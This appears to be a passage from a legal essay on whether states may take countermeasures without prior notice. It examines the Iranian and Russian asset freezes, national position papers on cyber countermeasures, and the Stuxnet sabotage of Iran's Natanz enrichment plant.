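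The steps that followed the freeze are harder to defend. The Treasury went beyond a freeze when it let banks pay themselves from Iranian deposits. The final settlement used the frozen money as security for commercial debts unrelated to the embassy, while the United States gave up the hostages' own claims against Iran. Iran's consent to these terms cures much of the problem, but Iran consented in order to get its money back. The freeze also had side effects that no later order could reverse. On 5 November, Iran had instructed Chase Manhattan Bank to pay about $4 million in interest due on 15 November. The freeze stopped the payment, and Chase and its fellow lenders then declared the whole $500 million loan in default.

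### Russia's reserves in February 2022

Other governments drew conclusions from the Iranian case. Carswell notes that members of the oil exporters' group OPEC placed $16.5 billion of their new bank deposits with American banks in 1979, but only $1.1 billion in 1980, when their total new deposits were slightly larger. He suspects that the freeze was one reason for the drop. The Soviet Union was already careful to owe American lenders more than it kept with them.

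Russia took similar precautions after the West sanctioned it for annexing Crimea in 2014. The dollar's share of its central bank reserves fell from about 46 per cent in 2017 to 11 per cent at the start of 2022. By then 22 per cent of the reserves was gold stored in Russia and 17 per cent was Chinese yuan. But the Bank of Russia had moved much of the rest into euros, which made up 34 per cent of the total. This protected it only if the United States acted without Europe.

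Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. The G7 leaders condemned the invasion the same day and called on Russia to withdraw its forces. On Saturday evening the European Commission, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves to soften the effect of sanctions. The European Union and the United States adopted the legal measures on Monday 28 February, and the US Treasury issued its order before American markets opened. An American official told reporters that the central bank had been trying to move assets over the weekend.

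So Russia had about a day and a half between the announcement and the ban, but most banks and markets were closed during that time. It had received general warnings for months. In December 2021 the G7 foreign ministers had threatened "massive consequences and severe cost" if Russia attacked. Public discussion of these consequences focused on a new gas pipeline and the SWIFT messaging system for bank payments. The governments did not publicly name the reserves as a target.

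On 13 March Finance Minister Anton Siluanov said that Russia could not use about $300 billion of its roughly $640 billion in reserves. Ten days later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told students in Moscow that nobody forecasting Western sanctions had imagined the freeze, and called it theft. The Bank of Russia explained in its annual report that it had bought gold and yuan in case of a political crisis, but had kept euros and dollars in case of a financial one, because Russian companies traded and borrowed in those currencies.

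Lavrov had an interest in making the freeze look outrageous, but his remark fits what the central bank had done with its money. A government that expected to lose access to its euros would hardly have left so many of them in Western Europe. Notice that named the reserves would have warned Russia of a freeze it apparently did not expect, and it could then have moved at least its cash deposits to banks in other countries within days. The Russian case is therefore about as strong as the Iranian one on breach, demand and urgency, but the identity of the states that acted raises a difficulty.

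### Acting for an injured state

Russia had attacked Ukraine, but Ukraine held very little of Russia's money. The states that held it had not been attacked. In their announcements, they called the measures sanctions and did not justify them as countermeasures.

One possible reason is that they did not think they needed to. International law gives the property of a foreign central bank strong protection against court judgments and seizure by creditors. Some lawyers hold that this immunity applies only to court proceedings, so a government can freeze reserves by executive order without breaking any obligation. The freeze would then be retorsion, and the rules on notice would not apply. Others reply that the immunity would provide little protection if governments could freeze by decree the assets their courts cannot touch. If they are right, the freezing states need a legal justification, and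 the obvious one is that the freezes were countermeasures.

But Article 52(2) allows an injured state to preserve "its rights", and in 2022 the rights most in need of preserving were Ukraine's. When a state breaches an obligation owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression, Article 48 lets any state demand that the breach stop. Article 54 leaves open what else such a state may do, because it refers to "lawful measures" rather than countermeasures.

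In its chapter on *Countermeasures*, the ILC's Commentary lists earlier cases in which states acted over wrongs done to others, and several of these states ignored notice periods. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States and some European countries immediately suspended the landing rights of the Polish and Soviet airlines, disregarding the suspension procedures in their aviation treaties. In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, the British government first planned to give Yugoslavia the full year's notice that their air agreement required. It then banned flights at once, arguing that President Slobodan Milosevic had "forfeited the right" to the notice "on moral and political grounds". Yugoslavia protested that the ban was unlawful.

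The list also includes asset freezes against Iraq in 1990 and Yugoslavia in 1998. Kuwait had consented to the measures against Iraq, and Britain had asked for the trade bans that other states imposed on Argentina during the Falklands conflict of 1982. The practice thus exists but is limited, and most of it comes from Western governments. The ILC called it embryonic. In some other cases, states chose a different legal argument. The Netherlands, for instance, cited a fundamental change of circumstances when it cut off treaty benefits to Suriname in 1982.

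Dias, writing two years after the invasion, finds still too little evidence of a general right to take countermeasures in the common interest, though she sees support growing because of the war in Ukraine. She rejects any such right for a state that the breach affects neither directly nor indirectly. That state may still help the injured state take countermeasures, as long as the help is itself lawful. This would not easily cover the freeze, because the governments holding the reserves imposed it themselves.

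If a common-interest right exists, it is sensibly read as having the same limits as the ordinary one, including those on acting without notice. It would be odd if an uninjured state could act without warning more freely than the injured state could. On that reading, the 2022 freeze would satisfy the urgency exception, provided that "its rights" can include the rights of the state on whose behalf the others act, which no court has decided.

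### From a temporary freeze to an indefinite one

About €210 billion of the Russian assets are in the European Union, most of them at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. For almost four years the EU had to renew its economic sanctions every six months by unanimous vote, so any one member could have released the assets. On 12 December 2025 the member states used an emergency clause in the EU treaties, which requires only a qualified majority, to ban the return of the assets to Russia indefinitely. The freeze therefore continued past the next renewal date, 31 January 2026, and entered its fifth year that February.

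The EU's leaders have said that the assets should stay frozen until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine. The Articles on State Responsibility would end a countermeasure on much the same conditions, and they set no maximum period. So a long freeze does not by itself stop being a countermeasure, provided that the owner can still recover the assets by complying.

The use of the money matters more. As bonds held for the Bank of Russia matured, Euroclear accumulated cash and earned interest on it. Since 2024 the EU has taken most of these profits for Ukraine, and they also back a $50 billion package of G7 loans. The EU argues that the profits belong to Euroclear, which owes the Bank of Russia no interest. That may be right as a matter of contract, but under the Iranian settlement the banks had to add interest for the whole period of the freeze. An owner who gets back only the original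 sum after many years has lost that interest, which is hard to reconcile with a measure meant only to hold the assets.

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine the frozen Russian cash itself. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations, and Russia would keep its claim against Euroclear. Belgium objected that it might have to repay Russia if Russia won in court or a peace agreement required the money's return. On 19 December the EU's leaders decided instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine's needs in 2026 and 2027, and reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay the debt. By then the Bank of Russia had sued Euroclear in Moscow for about 18 trillion roubles.

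Governments cannot justify any of these later steps as urgent. Once the ban was in force, Russia could not withdraw the reserves, so advance notice of a loan or a confiscation would not have given it a chance to move them. Article 52(2) covers the initial freeze in February 2022. Whatever governments do with the money afterwards has to satisfy the ordinary rules, including notice and an offer to negotiate.

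### Whether confiscation can be undone

The United States has gone furthest in law. An act of April 2024 authorises the president to confiscate Russian state assets for Ukraine's benefit, although American institutions hold only around $5 billion of them. Supporters of confiscation argue that it is reversible in the relevant sense because, unlike demolishing a building, it destroys nothing unique. Money is interchangeable, so a government that takes €10 billion today can pay back the same amount, with interest, in ten years.

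They also point to the size of Russia's debt. In February 2025 the World Bank, the Ukrainian government, the European Commission and the United Nations estimated the cost of reconstruction at $524 billion, well above the value of the frozen reserves. They argue that if Russia owes more than it has lost, a state that confiscates the reserves can credit the money against that debt and will never have to return it. This comes close to Arangio-Ruiz's condition that a protective measure should be worth no more than the compensation due. The freeze would have failed his test in February 2022, because the war was only a few days old and the compensation due was still less than the value of the reserves.

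The objection is that such a credit would be a final payment, and countermeasures are supposed to be temporary pressure. The Commentary's chapter on *Countermeasures* excludes "the creation of new situations which cannot be rectified whatever the response" of the target. If Ukraine has spent the money, Russia cannot recover it by withdrawing its troops. It would have to rely on a promise that some parliament will later vote to repay it. Confiscation also removes leverage, because frozen reserves give Russia a reason to settle, much as the frozen deposits did for Iran. A leaked American peace plan of November 2025 already treated the reserves as something to bargain over.

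The best argument for confiscation is that money is interchangeable, and it would be fairly convincing if the confiscating state set aside an equal sum and made a binding commitment to return it. Without such a guarantee, a transfer to Ukraine is reversible only in the sense that almost any financial loss is. The argument from Russia's debt is about whether Russia would deserve to get the money back. Russia does owe reparation, but countermeasures are meant to make it pay. The Articles do not provide for a government to collect the debt itself before any tribunal has fixed the amount.

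The two freezes are good precedents for acting without warning partly because the acting governments could reach the money through companies under their own authority, without entering Iran or Russia. The Iranian deposits in London were a borderline case, and the other Western governments accepted the American order reluctantly. Both measures were also public from the start. Bani-Sadr and Lavrov could denounce them within hours or weeks, their central banks could go to court, and Iran and Russia knew what they had to do to get the money back. The governments that froze the money could also release it with a signature until somebody spent it or used it to pay a debt.

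## Government positions on cyber operations without notice

Most of the recent debate about acting without notice has concerned cyber operations, because a government that wants to stop a cyberattack may have to disable computers in another country, often through a software flaw that the owner could repair within hours of a warning. The governments that froze Iranian and Russian money, by contrast, mostly gave orders to banks they had authority over.

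From April to June 2022, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) paralysed Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, left teachers unpaid and cut doctors off from patients' records. According to Dias, the attackers were two criminal groups based in Russia. They demanded $25 million, and one of them called for the overthrow of the government. It is uncertain whether any state was legally responsible. If one was, Costa Rica could have taken countermeasures against it, for example by disabling the servers behind the attack. Under Article 52(1), Costa Rica would first have had to call on that state to stop, notify it of the planned countermeasures and offer to negotiate, while the attack continued.

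### Speed, evasion and secret methods

Governments give three reasons for not warning the target, and Article 52(2) does not treat them alike.

One reason for acting without notice is speed. Malware can spread through a network in minutes, and the United Kingdom has pointed out that a cyber operation may begin and end almost instantly. Article 52(2) expressly covers "urgent" countermeasures. But a countermeasure is lawful only against the state responsible for the breach, and tracing an attack to a government usually takes much longer than writing to that government. Finland observed in 2020 that a victim may be able to attribute an operation only after it is over. In the same year Paul Ney, general counsel of the US Defense Department, said that military lawyers often cannot establish in time that an act is wrongful and attributable to a state, and that countermeasures are then unavailable.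 Speed therefore justifies acting without notice mainly when the victim already knows who is attacking, for instance in a campaign that has gone on for weeks and is getting worse.

In 2021, Brazil drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It reasoned that attackers can pose as someone else, so a hurried response may hit an innocent state, and that the pace of events makes escalation more likely.

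Another reason to act without notice is that a warning could help the target evade the operation. Many cyber operations depend on a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw, and a target that expects an operation can change its passwords, update its software or move its work to other machines. Article 52(2) does not mention evasion, but the ILC's Commentary gives it as the reason for the exception, and a target that switches servers is much like a debtor who moves deposits to another bank. Article 52(1)(b) requires the injured state to announce its decision to take countermeasures, but does not expressly require it to name the method or the date, so a target that receives a vague notice may not know whether to expect a trade ban or a cyber operation. Still, a competent security service would probably check its networks in either case, so evasion remains a good argument wherever the target could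 find the weakness in time.

The remaining reason for acting without notice is that a warning may expose a secret method. A technique for entering foreign networks can work against many targets until one of them discovers it. Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, said in May 2018 that international law could not rightly require a state to expose "highly sensitive capabilities" in order to take a countermeasure.

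Withholding notice to keep a method secret goes beyond Article 52(2). Part of the case for it repeats the evasion argument, because a target that learns the method will block it. The rest concerns the method's value in later operations, perhaps against other states, and the responsible state has not violated any right of the injured state by threatening that value. This concern does not depend on urgency either, since it would apply equally to a response planned for two years. The Commentary's passage on protecting a state's ability to take countermeasures at all concerns assets that the target may put out of reach during the present dispute, though a defender can argue that it includes future countermeasures. On that reading, a state could skip notice for any secret operation, however slow. The secrecy argument would also justify permanent silence, because an explanation after the operation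 might expose the method just as a warning would.

### Notice as the rule, with an urgent exception

Governments have stated their views on these questions mostly in national position papers on international law in cyberspace. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), in *Government of Republic of Korea Announces its Position on Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, counted 32 countries with such papers in June 2025. The Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database, quotes statements by 26 states on its page *Countermeasures*, and 14 of them discuss notice or a prior demand.

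The most orthodox positions follow the ILC's text closely. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (February 2024) says that an injured state must make a demand, announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases it allows a state to act "without such prior notification" to preserve its rights, but it makes no exception to the demand. Austria took the same position in April 2024, writing that "the notification requirement may not apply" to urgent countermeasures and that cyber operations may make such measures particularly necessary. Sweden had said much the same in 2022.

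The Netherlands and France published similar views in 2019. The Dutch government said that a state need not give notice if it must act immediately to enforce its rights and prevent further damage. France allowed a victim state to act without informing the other state "where there is a need to protect its rights", and thought this particularly relevant online because attackers make their operations hard to trace. That reason is a little odd, because a state that doesn't know whom to notify has no lawful target for a countermeasure either.

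Austria also said that the law of state responsibility cannot justify preventive operations before a breach, such as placing "logic bombs" (hidden code that does damage when triggered) in another state's networks. This restricts states that want to respond quickly, because a state that can disable a foreign system within minutes of an attack has often entered that system beforehand. If the entry was unlawful, the later breach does not excuse it. In 2021, Germany accepted that a state may explore foreign networks to prepare a countermeasure, provided that the exploration itself meets the requirements for countermeasures. This covers only preparation after the breach.

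In 2025 two more governments stressed restraint. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), in *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, wrote that a state must "in principle" give notice and a chance to stop before taking countermeasures. This wording leaves room for exceptions, but the ministry did not name any. It also said that countermeasures are a last resort, available only after a state has exhausted efforts at peaceful settlement. This requirement is stricter than the 2001 text and close to the draft Arangio-Ruiz proposed in 1992. Colombia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), in *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, likewise said that states must first seek a peaceful settlement of any dispute that may endanger peace, but did not regard this duty as absolute.

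### States that deny an absolute duty

Israel rejected the duty most directly. In a December 2020 speech, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, the government lawyer Roy Schöndorf said there was "no absolute duty under international law" to give advance notice of a cyber countermeasure. His main reason was that a target that anticipates a cyber operation may defeat it. He thought notice was more realistic in international trade, where a government can reconsider its conduct but cannot block the response.

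Schöndorf said that he was echoing the United Kingdom, the United States and other states. He was right about the United Kingdom. In 2018 Wright had said that his government departed from the ILC's work on countermeasures only on advance notice, and that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion was not "always legally obliged" to give it. But he also said that the secrecy of the response must be necessary and proportionate to the original breach.

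The American statements were more cautious. In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said that an injured state must generally make a "prior demand", but did not mention a separate duty to announce the countermeasure. In 2020 Ney said that notice was required under the traditional view, and reported that states disagreed over whether secrecy or urgency could remove that requirement in cyberspace. Neither speaker expressly rejected the duty. Israel's reading makes more sense given that the United States had objected to compulsory negotiation and other procedural conditions before 2001.

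Norway accepted in 2021 that a state should normally give notice of countermeasures, but it allowed two exceptions, neither of which mentions urgency. A state may skip notice if giving it would prevent the countermeasure from having the necessary effect, or if it "might reveal sensitive methods or capabilities". Norway's example was an operation to disrupt the systems that another state was using to interfere in an election. Election interference has a deadline, so the ordinary exception for urgent countermeasures would probably cover that case. But Norway's wording would also allow an unannounced response months after the vote if notice might reveal a secret technique.

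In 2023, Denmark accepted the procedural requirements but said that compliance "may not be feasible in all circumstances" in cyberspace. It did not specify the limits of this flexibility. Canada wrote in 2022 that state practice still had to define the scope of notification.

Other governments have listed the conditions for countermeasures without mentioning notice. New Zealand did so in 2020, and its updated statement, *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025), left the list unchanged, although other governments had debated notice in the meantime. The omission suggests that New Zealand does not consider notice essential, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the well-established rule that countermeasures must be temporary.

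The New Zealand paper also states the ministry's view that sovereignty does not prohibit a state from taking necessary defensive measures against malicious cyber actors if the destructive effects are minimal. An operation that breaches no obligation is not a countermeasure, so it requires no notice. Thailand takes a much stricter view, under which a state violates sovereignty by causing harmful effects on computer systems in another state's territory. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same small operation needs any justification, even before considering Article 52.

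### Dropping the prior demand as well

Article 52(2) leaves the requirement of a prior demand in place, but in 2024 Dias counted at least five states that would relax it too: the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica. Their published texts support the count, though some go further than others.

Switzerland, Italy and the United States, all writing in 2021, confined the exception to cases that require quick action. Switzerland said that a state must in principle first call for the violation to stop and announce its planned measures, but that cyber operations requiring an immediate response may be an exception. Italy described the demand and the notice together and said that the requirement may lapse "if immediate action is needed". The United States kept Egan's general rule of a prior demand but added "unless urgent countermeasures are necessary to preserve the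 injured State's rights". It thus waived the demand in almost the same words that the ILC used in Article 52(2) to waive the notice.

The United Kingdom and Costa Rica went further. In its 2021 statement, the British government expressly included the call to comply within "prior notice" and denied that a state must give such notice "in all circumstances". It said the duty may not apply when a state is responding to a covert cyber intrusion, or when the countermeasure itself depends on covert cyber capabilities. Under the second exception, a government could use a secret cyber operation to respond to a breach of a fisheries treaty without first objecting to the breach. The only limit is that acting without notice must be necessary and proportionate to the aim of inducing compliance.

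Costa Rica published its position in July 2023, a year after the ransomware attacks. It listed the requirements to demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, then said that a state need not meet any requirement that "would defeat the purpose of the intended countermeasures". This is the broadest of the five exceptions, since it requires neither urgency nor secrecy. Dias describes all five states as making an exception for urgent or immediate action, which is accurate for three of them, but the British and Costa Rican exceptions are broader.

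Dias finds the positions of several other states, including Denmark, less clear because they explicitly say only that the notice may be dropped in urgent cases. The doubt is justified for Denmark, whose government referred to the procedural requirements in the plural and then said that "these obligations" may not be feasible, so it may have meant that the demand can be dropped too.

### Making a demand without revealing the plan

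Dias argues that all these states must still make a prior demand, but that doing so would do them little harm. An earlier condemnation can count as the demand if the breach continues or recurs, and so can a collective protest. Dias gives the example of the UN General Assembly's 2022 resolution condemning Russia's aggression against Ukraine. If Ukraine disabled a Russian military network a year later as a countermeasure, it could cite that resolution as its demand. The resolution would not have revealed the target, method or date to Russia.

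This largely answers the arguments from evasion and secret methods, because a demand concerns the other state's conduct and need not mention a countermeasure. It also answers the argument from speed when the breach is part of a longer pattern. For example, Costa Rica could have publicly called on the state concerned to stop the first attacks in April 2022, then relied on that statement when the attacks continued in May.

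It is harder to say how general a demand can be. A resolution about an invasion would not cover the breach of an unrelated trade agreement. A government might issue a standing demand, such as an annual statement calling on a named rival to respect all its obligations. Dias thinks that even a very general condemnation may be enough if it covers the wrongful act. The United States judges each demand on its circumstances and has said the purpose is to give the other state notice of the claim and an opportunity to respond. A standing demand to end intrusions into the power grid could serve that purpose if the rival knew which intrusions were at issue, but a demand to obey international law in general would not, because the rival would have no particular accusation to answer.

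A general protest is least useful to a state that wants to hide what it knows. Suppose a government has found foreign agents inside its defence ministry's network and is quietly watching them. If it tells their government to stop, the agents will learn they have been noticed and will probably change their methods. An old protest against earlier intrusions might still cover the new one, but without such a protest, the government must either make a demand that reveals what it knows or break the rule. This is the strongest case for the British exception for covert intrusions, but it is much narrower than the one the British text describes.

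### When notice would defeat the measure

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, treats notice as normally required, but not in every case. In the commentary on Rule 21, the experts accepted that an injured state may act at once to preserve its rights and avoid further injury, and that it need not give notice if doing so would make the countermeasure meaningless. They wrote as individuals, so their view is evidence of the law only in the way that other scholarship is.

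Under the test Dias proposes, a state may skip the notice and the offer of talks if they would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure and if the opportunity to settle the dispute peacefully is not lost. The matter need not be urgent. The first condition resembles the wording that Tams suggested in 2002, and the second is a safeguard that Tams's wording lacked.

Dias's test leads to a different result from Article 52(2) when a dispute has gone on for some time. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency has wiped a state's land registry and kept the only copy on a server abroad. The injured state has demanded the copy for a year without success and now plans to break into the server and retrieve it. If the state gave notice, the agency would move the copy. After a year it is hard to call the matter urgent, so Article 52(2) arguably requires notice even though notice would be self-defeating. Under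 Dias's test, the state may retrieve the copy first, then explain itself and offer talks.

In support, Dias observes that the *Air Services* arbitrators did not say that the effort to settle a dispute had to come before the countermeasure. A government that has ignored a demand may also be unwilling to negotiate until it faces pressure. Dias gives the example of reparation for genocide or environmental harm, where the damage is already done and the responsible state refuses to negotiate.

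One objection is that the exception would replace the rule. Nearly every covert cyber operation works better without warning, and many would fail if the target were warned. Because the injured state chooses its own countermeasure, it could always avoid giving notice by choosing one that depends on surprise. The second part of the test does little to prevent this, because a state can almost always offer talks afterwards. States would then have to give notice mainly for measures the target cannot easily avoid, such as tariffs and suspended flights.

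A supporter of Dias's test can reasonably reply that those are the cases in which notice has always worked, and that the prior demand would still apply to the rest. But this does not address a state that chooses a secret operation when an announced measure would have been just as effective. The test needs a further condition, that the state had no effective countermeasure it could have announced. The British requirement that acting without notice must itself be necessary could supply this condition if governments took it seriously. With that addition, Dias's test is a better rule for cyber operations than the ILC's text, though it is still a proposal for what the law should be.

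### Whether the statements have changed custom

South Korea's ministry said that position papers contribute to the practice from which international norms form. Shin (2025), in *National Position of the Republic of Korea on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, agrees that they can speed up this process where technology moves faster than the law. But Shin calls the papers "merely declaratory" because they do not guarantee that a government will act on them. Shin also doubts that a minority of the UN's 193 members can set rules for everyone.

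The minority is also unrepresentative. Of the fourteen states in the toolkit that discuss notice or a demand, ten are European and the others are Canada, Costa Rica, Israel and the United States. ComplexDiscovery reports that even among NATO members, only 17 had issued their own positions by early 2026, while ten more had only a joint European Union declaration of November 2024 and five had no position. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told a new UN forum on cyber security in 2026 that states still needed a better common understanding of how international law applies.

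None of the fourteen states insists on notice in every case, and several that otherwise follow the ILC's text expressly apply the urgent exception to cyber operations. A state that acts without notice in a real emergency can therefore cite fairly broad support. Far fewer states support the wider exceptions. Only the United Kingdom and Norway clearly accept the protection of secret methods as a sufficient reason to act without notice, and only a handful of states would drop the requirement of a prior demand, which the ICJ affirmed in 1997. Dias concludes that changing that requirement would take more state practice and more acceptance as law.

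Some governments would say that the law did not have to change, because custom never required advance notice. Even if they are right, they must still call on the responsible state to meet its obligations.

Governments use the word "notice" inconsistently, which makes any count of those that support acting without it less reliable. British officials use "prior notice" to include the demand, while American officials say the demand is meant to give "notice" of the claim. Delerue (2025), in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, found that governments similarly often confuse two grounds on which an uninjured state might take countermeasures. A government that uses "notice" for both duties may not have decided which one it wants to relax.

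There is also very little state practice. Few governments have publicly defended a cyber operation as a countermeasure, let alone as one they could lawfully take without notice. The United States has acknowledged offensive cyber operations against Russia in support of Ukraine. Delerue mentions countermeasures by uninjured states as one possible justification for such conduct, but that theory concerns who may respond and doesn't settle whether they must give notice. The governments that most want to keep their methods secret are also the least likely to set precedents. If a state never admits to an operation, as with the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, it makes no legal claim that other states could accept or reject.

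## Stuxnet, a sabotage operation never announced

Stuxnet was malicious software that security researchers discovered in June 2010. It had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Enriched uranium can be used in reactors and, if enriched far enough, in bombs. American and Israeli intelligence were early suspects, CBS News reported. In June 2012 *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, described a joint operation that two American presidents had approved. Most observers accept this account, but neither government has formally acknowledged the operation.

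### The damage and how long it lasted

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which drew on the reports of international nuclear inspectors. Iran replaced roughly that number in late 2009 or early 2010, just after the plant reached a peak of 8,692. Albright and his colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Up to ten per cent of Iran's centrifuges failed every year anyway, and a badly made batch could have broken down together.

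Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm. A few days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". Albright's institute later concluded, in a report quoted by the Iran Times, that the attack delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but did not slow the growth of Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

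Arthur (2013), in *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants*, reported that the security company Symantec had traced an early version of Stuxnet to 2005. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), that version was apparently active by late 2007. The sabotage therefore probably went on for two to three years before anyone outside discovered it, after about two years of preparation.

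### Iran's breach and the Security Council's demands

By late 2007 Iran had been under orders to stop enrichment for over a year. The UN Security Council first demanded this in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December. By 2010 the International Atomic Energy Agency was reporting on Iran's compliance with Resolutions 1737, 1747 and 1803 (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, 2010). Iran called the resolutions unlawful and kept enriching. But UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions, so there is a good case that Iran was in breach. The resolutions can also serve as the prior demand, since Dias accepts a collective protest by the Security Council as one.

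The suspected states' right to respond is less clear. The United States could point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the ILC gave disarmament treaties as an example of agreements whose breach may injure every party. It would have to show that Iran had violated the treaty and not only the resolutions. Israel never joined the treaty, so it would have to argue that Iran's defiance of the Council specially affected it, perhaps by citing Iranian leaders' threats against it.

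The Council did not authorise the sabotage either. Schmitt (2014), in *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations*, explains that the Council can authorise even physical damage to a state's computer systems, and that such damage is then lawful without being a countermeasure. The resolutions on Iran provided for sanctions and required further decisions for additional measures. That requirement concerns the Council's own next steps, so it does not clearly remove an injured state's right to take countermeasures. But it makes it hard to present the sabotage as enforcement of the Council's decisions.

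### Whether the operation was urgent

A warning would have defeated the operation, because Iran could have searched its computers and removed the software. Ahmadinejad said that Iranian experts took steps against the attack once they had found it. The operation therefore meets the necessity test in Article 52(2), which is whether notice would have prevented the measure.

Urgency is harder to show. A government that spends years preparing an operation cannot easily claim that it had no time to give notice. A defender of the operation could reply that the preparation is irrelevant, since police may plan a raid for months and still have good reason to enter without warning. Iran was also adding centrifuges throughout this period, which made its breach more serious and a later halt harder to obtain.

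This reply is reasonable about the preparation, but the sabotage itself was also slow. The early version attacked only a third of the centrifuge groups in a section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security was unsure why, but said this could have damaged many machines without making the operators suspicious. A measure that works gradually over two or three years is hard to call "urgent". Stuxnet would more easily meet the tests that Norway and Dias favour, which do not require urgency.

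### Permanent damage and the ban on force

The sabotage destroyed centrifuges that Iran could not get back by complying. Iran could build replacements, but the Iran Times quotes an estimate that it had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in all. A defender of the operation might argue that countermeasures need to be reversible only as far as possible. They might also argue that milder pressure had failed, though in late 2007 the Security Council's first sanctions were less than a year old.

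The physical damage also raises a more serious problem, because countermeasures must not involve force. Schmitt considers it clear that a cyber operation uses force if it damages or destroys objects beyond a minimal level. The loss of 1,000 centrifuges would easily exceed that. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, summarising their work in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* in 2024, noted that many people call Stuxnet a use of force but no state has done so. Lawyers also disagree about whether it was an "armed attack", the graver kind of force that gives the victim a right of self-defence.

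If Schmitt is right about physical damage, Stuxnet was not a lawful countermeasure, even if no notice was required. Schmitt describes a minority view, which the ICJ judge Bruno Simma put forward in a 2003 opinion, that a state may answer a limited use of force with limited force. This view would not justify Stuxnet, because Iran did not use force by enriching uranium. Self-defence would require an armed attack that had occurred or, on the wider view, was imminent. The UN Charter also requires a state acting in self-defence to report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and no state reported Stuxnet.

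Stuxnet also spread far beyond Natanz, which Albright and colleagues thought was unintentional. Even a valid countermeasure against Iran would not have excused a breach of obligations owed to the other countries whose computers Stuxnet reached.

### Surprise and secrecy

A similar operation that did less damage might stay below the threshold of force, but it would still raise the question of whether a state can take a countermeasure it never admits to.

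A state uses surprise when it gives no notice before it acts, and secrecy when it does not acknowledge the act even afterwards. American law makes a related distinction between covert action and clandestine activity. In a covert action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". In a clandestine activity, the operation itself is hidden too. Until Stuxnet was discovered in 2010, both the operation and who was behind it were hidden. Afterwards the sabotage was publicly known, but no government officially confirmed who was behind it.

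Carter froze Iranian assets in 1979 without warning, but he did so openly. Schmitt describes a similar cyber operation, in which a state whose banks are under a serious and unlawful cyberattack blocks the responsible state from accessing its bank accounts electronically. The injured state gives no notice, for the same reason as with an ordinary freeze. The account holder will soon discover the block, and the injured state can then explain it without making it less effective.

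A state usually no longer needs surprise once the measure is in place, but it may want secrecy for much longer to avoid retaliation, protect its methods or spare an ally embarrassment. Article 52(2) seems only to postpone notice, and it does not expressly allow a state to conceal its responsibility indefinitely.

Secrecy, unlike surprise, also conflicts with the purpose of countermeasures. To respond to pressure by complying, the responsible state seems to need to know what is happening to it, who is doing it and how to make it stop. Iran may not have known even the first of these until it discovered the sabotage, because its centrifuges were unreliable and the software hid its effects from the plant's operators. A government will not change its nuclear policy in response to failures it attributes to poor workmanship.

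Stuxnet may not have been the only operation of this kind. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) reported the discovery of another cyber weapon, which distorted calculations. Engineers who get wrong results because of such malware may blame their own design for years.

### Whether covert pressure can induce compliance

One answer is that the target does not need to know anything if the measure itself ends the breach. On Dias's reading, "to induce" compliance can include securing it. She argues that there is little difference between coercing a state directly and indirectly, and that direct action is sometimes the only way to make it comply. The argument fits the case of a computer attacking another country's hospitals, since disabling it stops the attack whether or not its owner knows why. If the same reasoning applied to Natanz,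 each broken centrifuge would have meant one fewer machine operating in breach of the Council's demand.

The way Stuxnet worked also supports this argument. It did its damage by changing the speed of running centrifuges, so the damage would have stopped if Iran had switched them off as the Council demanded. The measure would have ended with the breach, as a countermeasure should, without any message between the governments.

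But the sabotage did not bring Iran into compliance. Most of the centrifuges survived, and the plant's production of enriched uranium rose during the same months in which Iran replaced the 1,000 machines. Stuxnet may have made the breach smaller, which would have benefited the states that wanted to delay Iran, but it did not end the breach. Dias herself says that a measure that can neither stop the breach nor induce reparation is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. A defender of Stuxnet would have to show that the damage was at least likely to make Iran stop.

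A government can feel pressure from an opponent that says nothing. By November 2010 Salehi was blaming "Westerners" for the virus, and the Security Council had been telling Iran for four years what it wanted, so Iran could have concluded that the attacks would end if it stopped enriching. David Albright told CBS News that the attack had hit the Iranians' confidence and would make them feel more vulnerable. Rivals often communicate in this way, and a state can respond to an attack that nobody has claimed.

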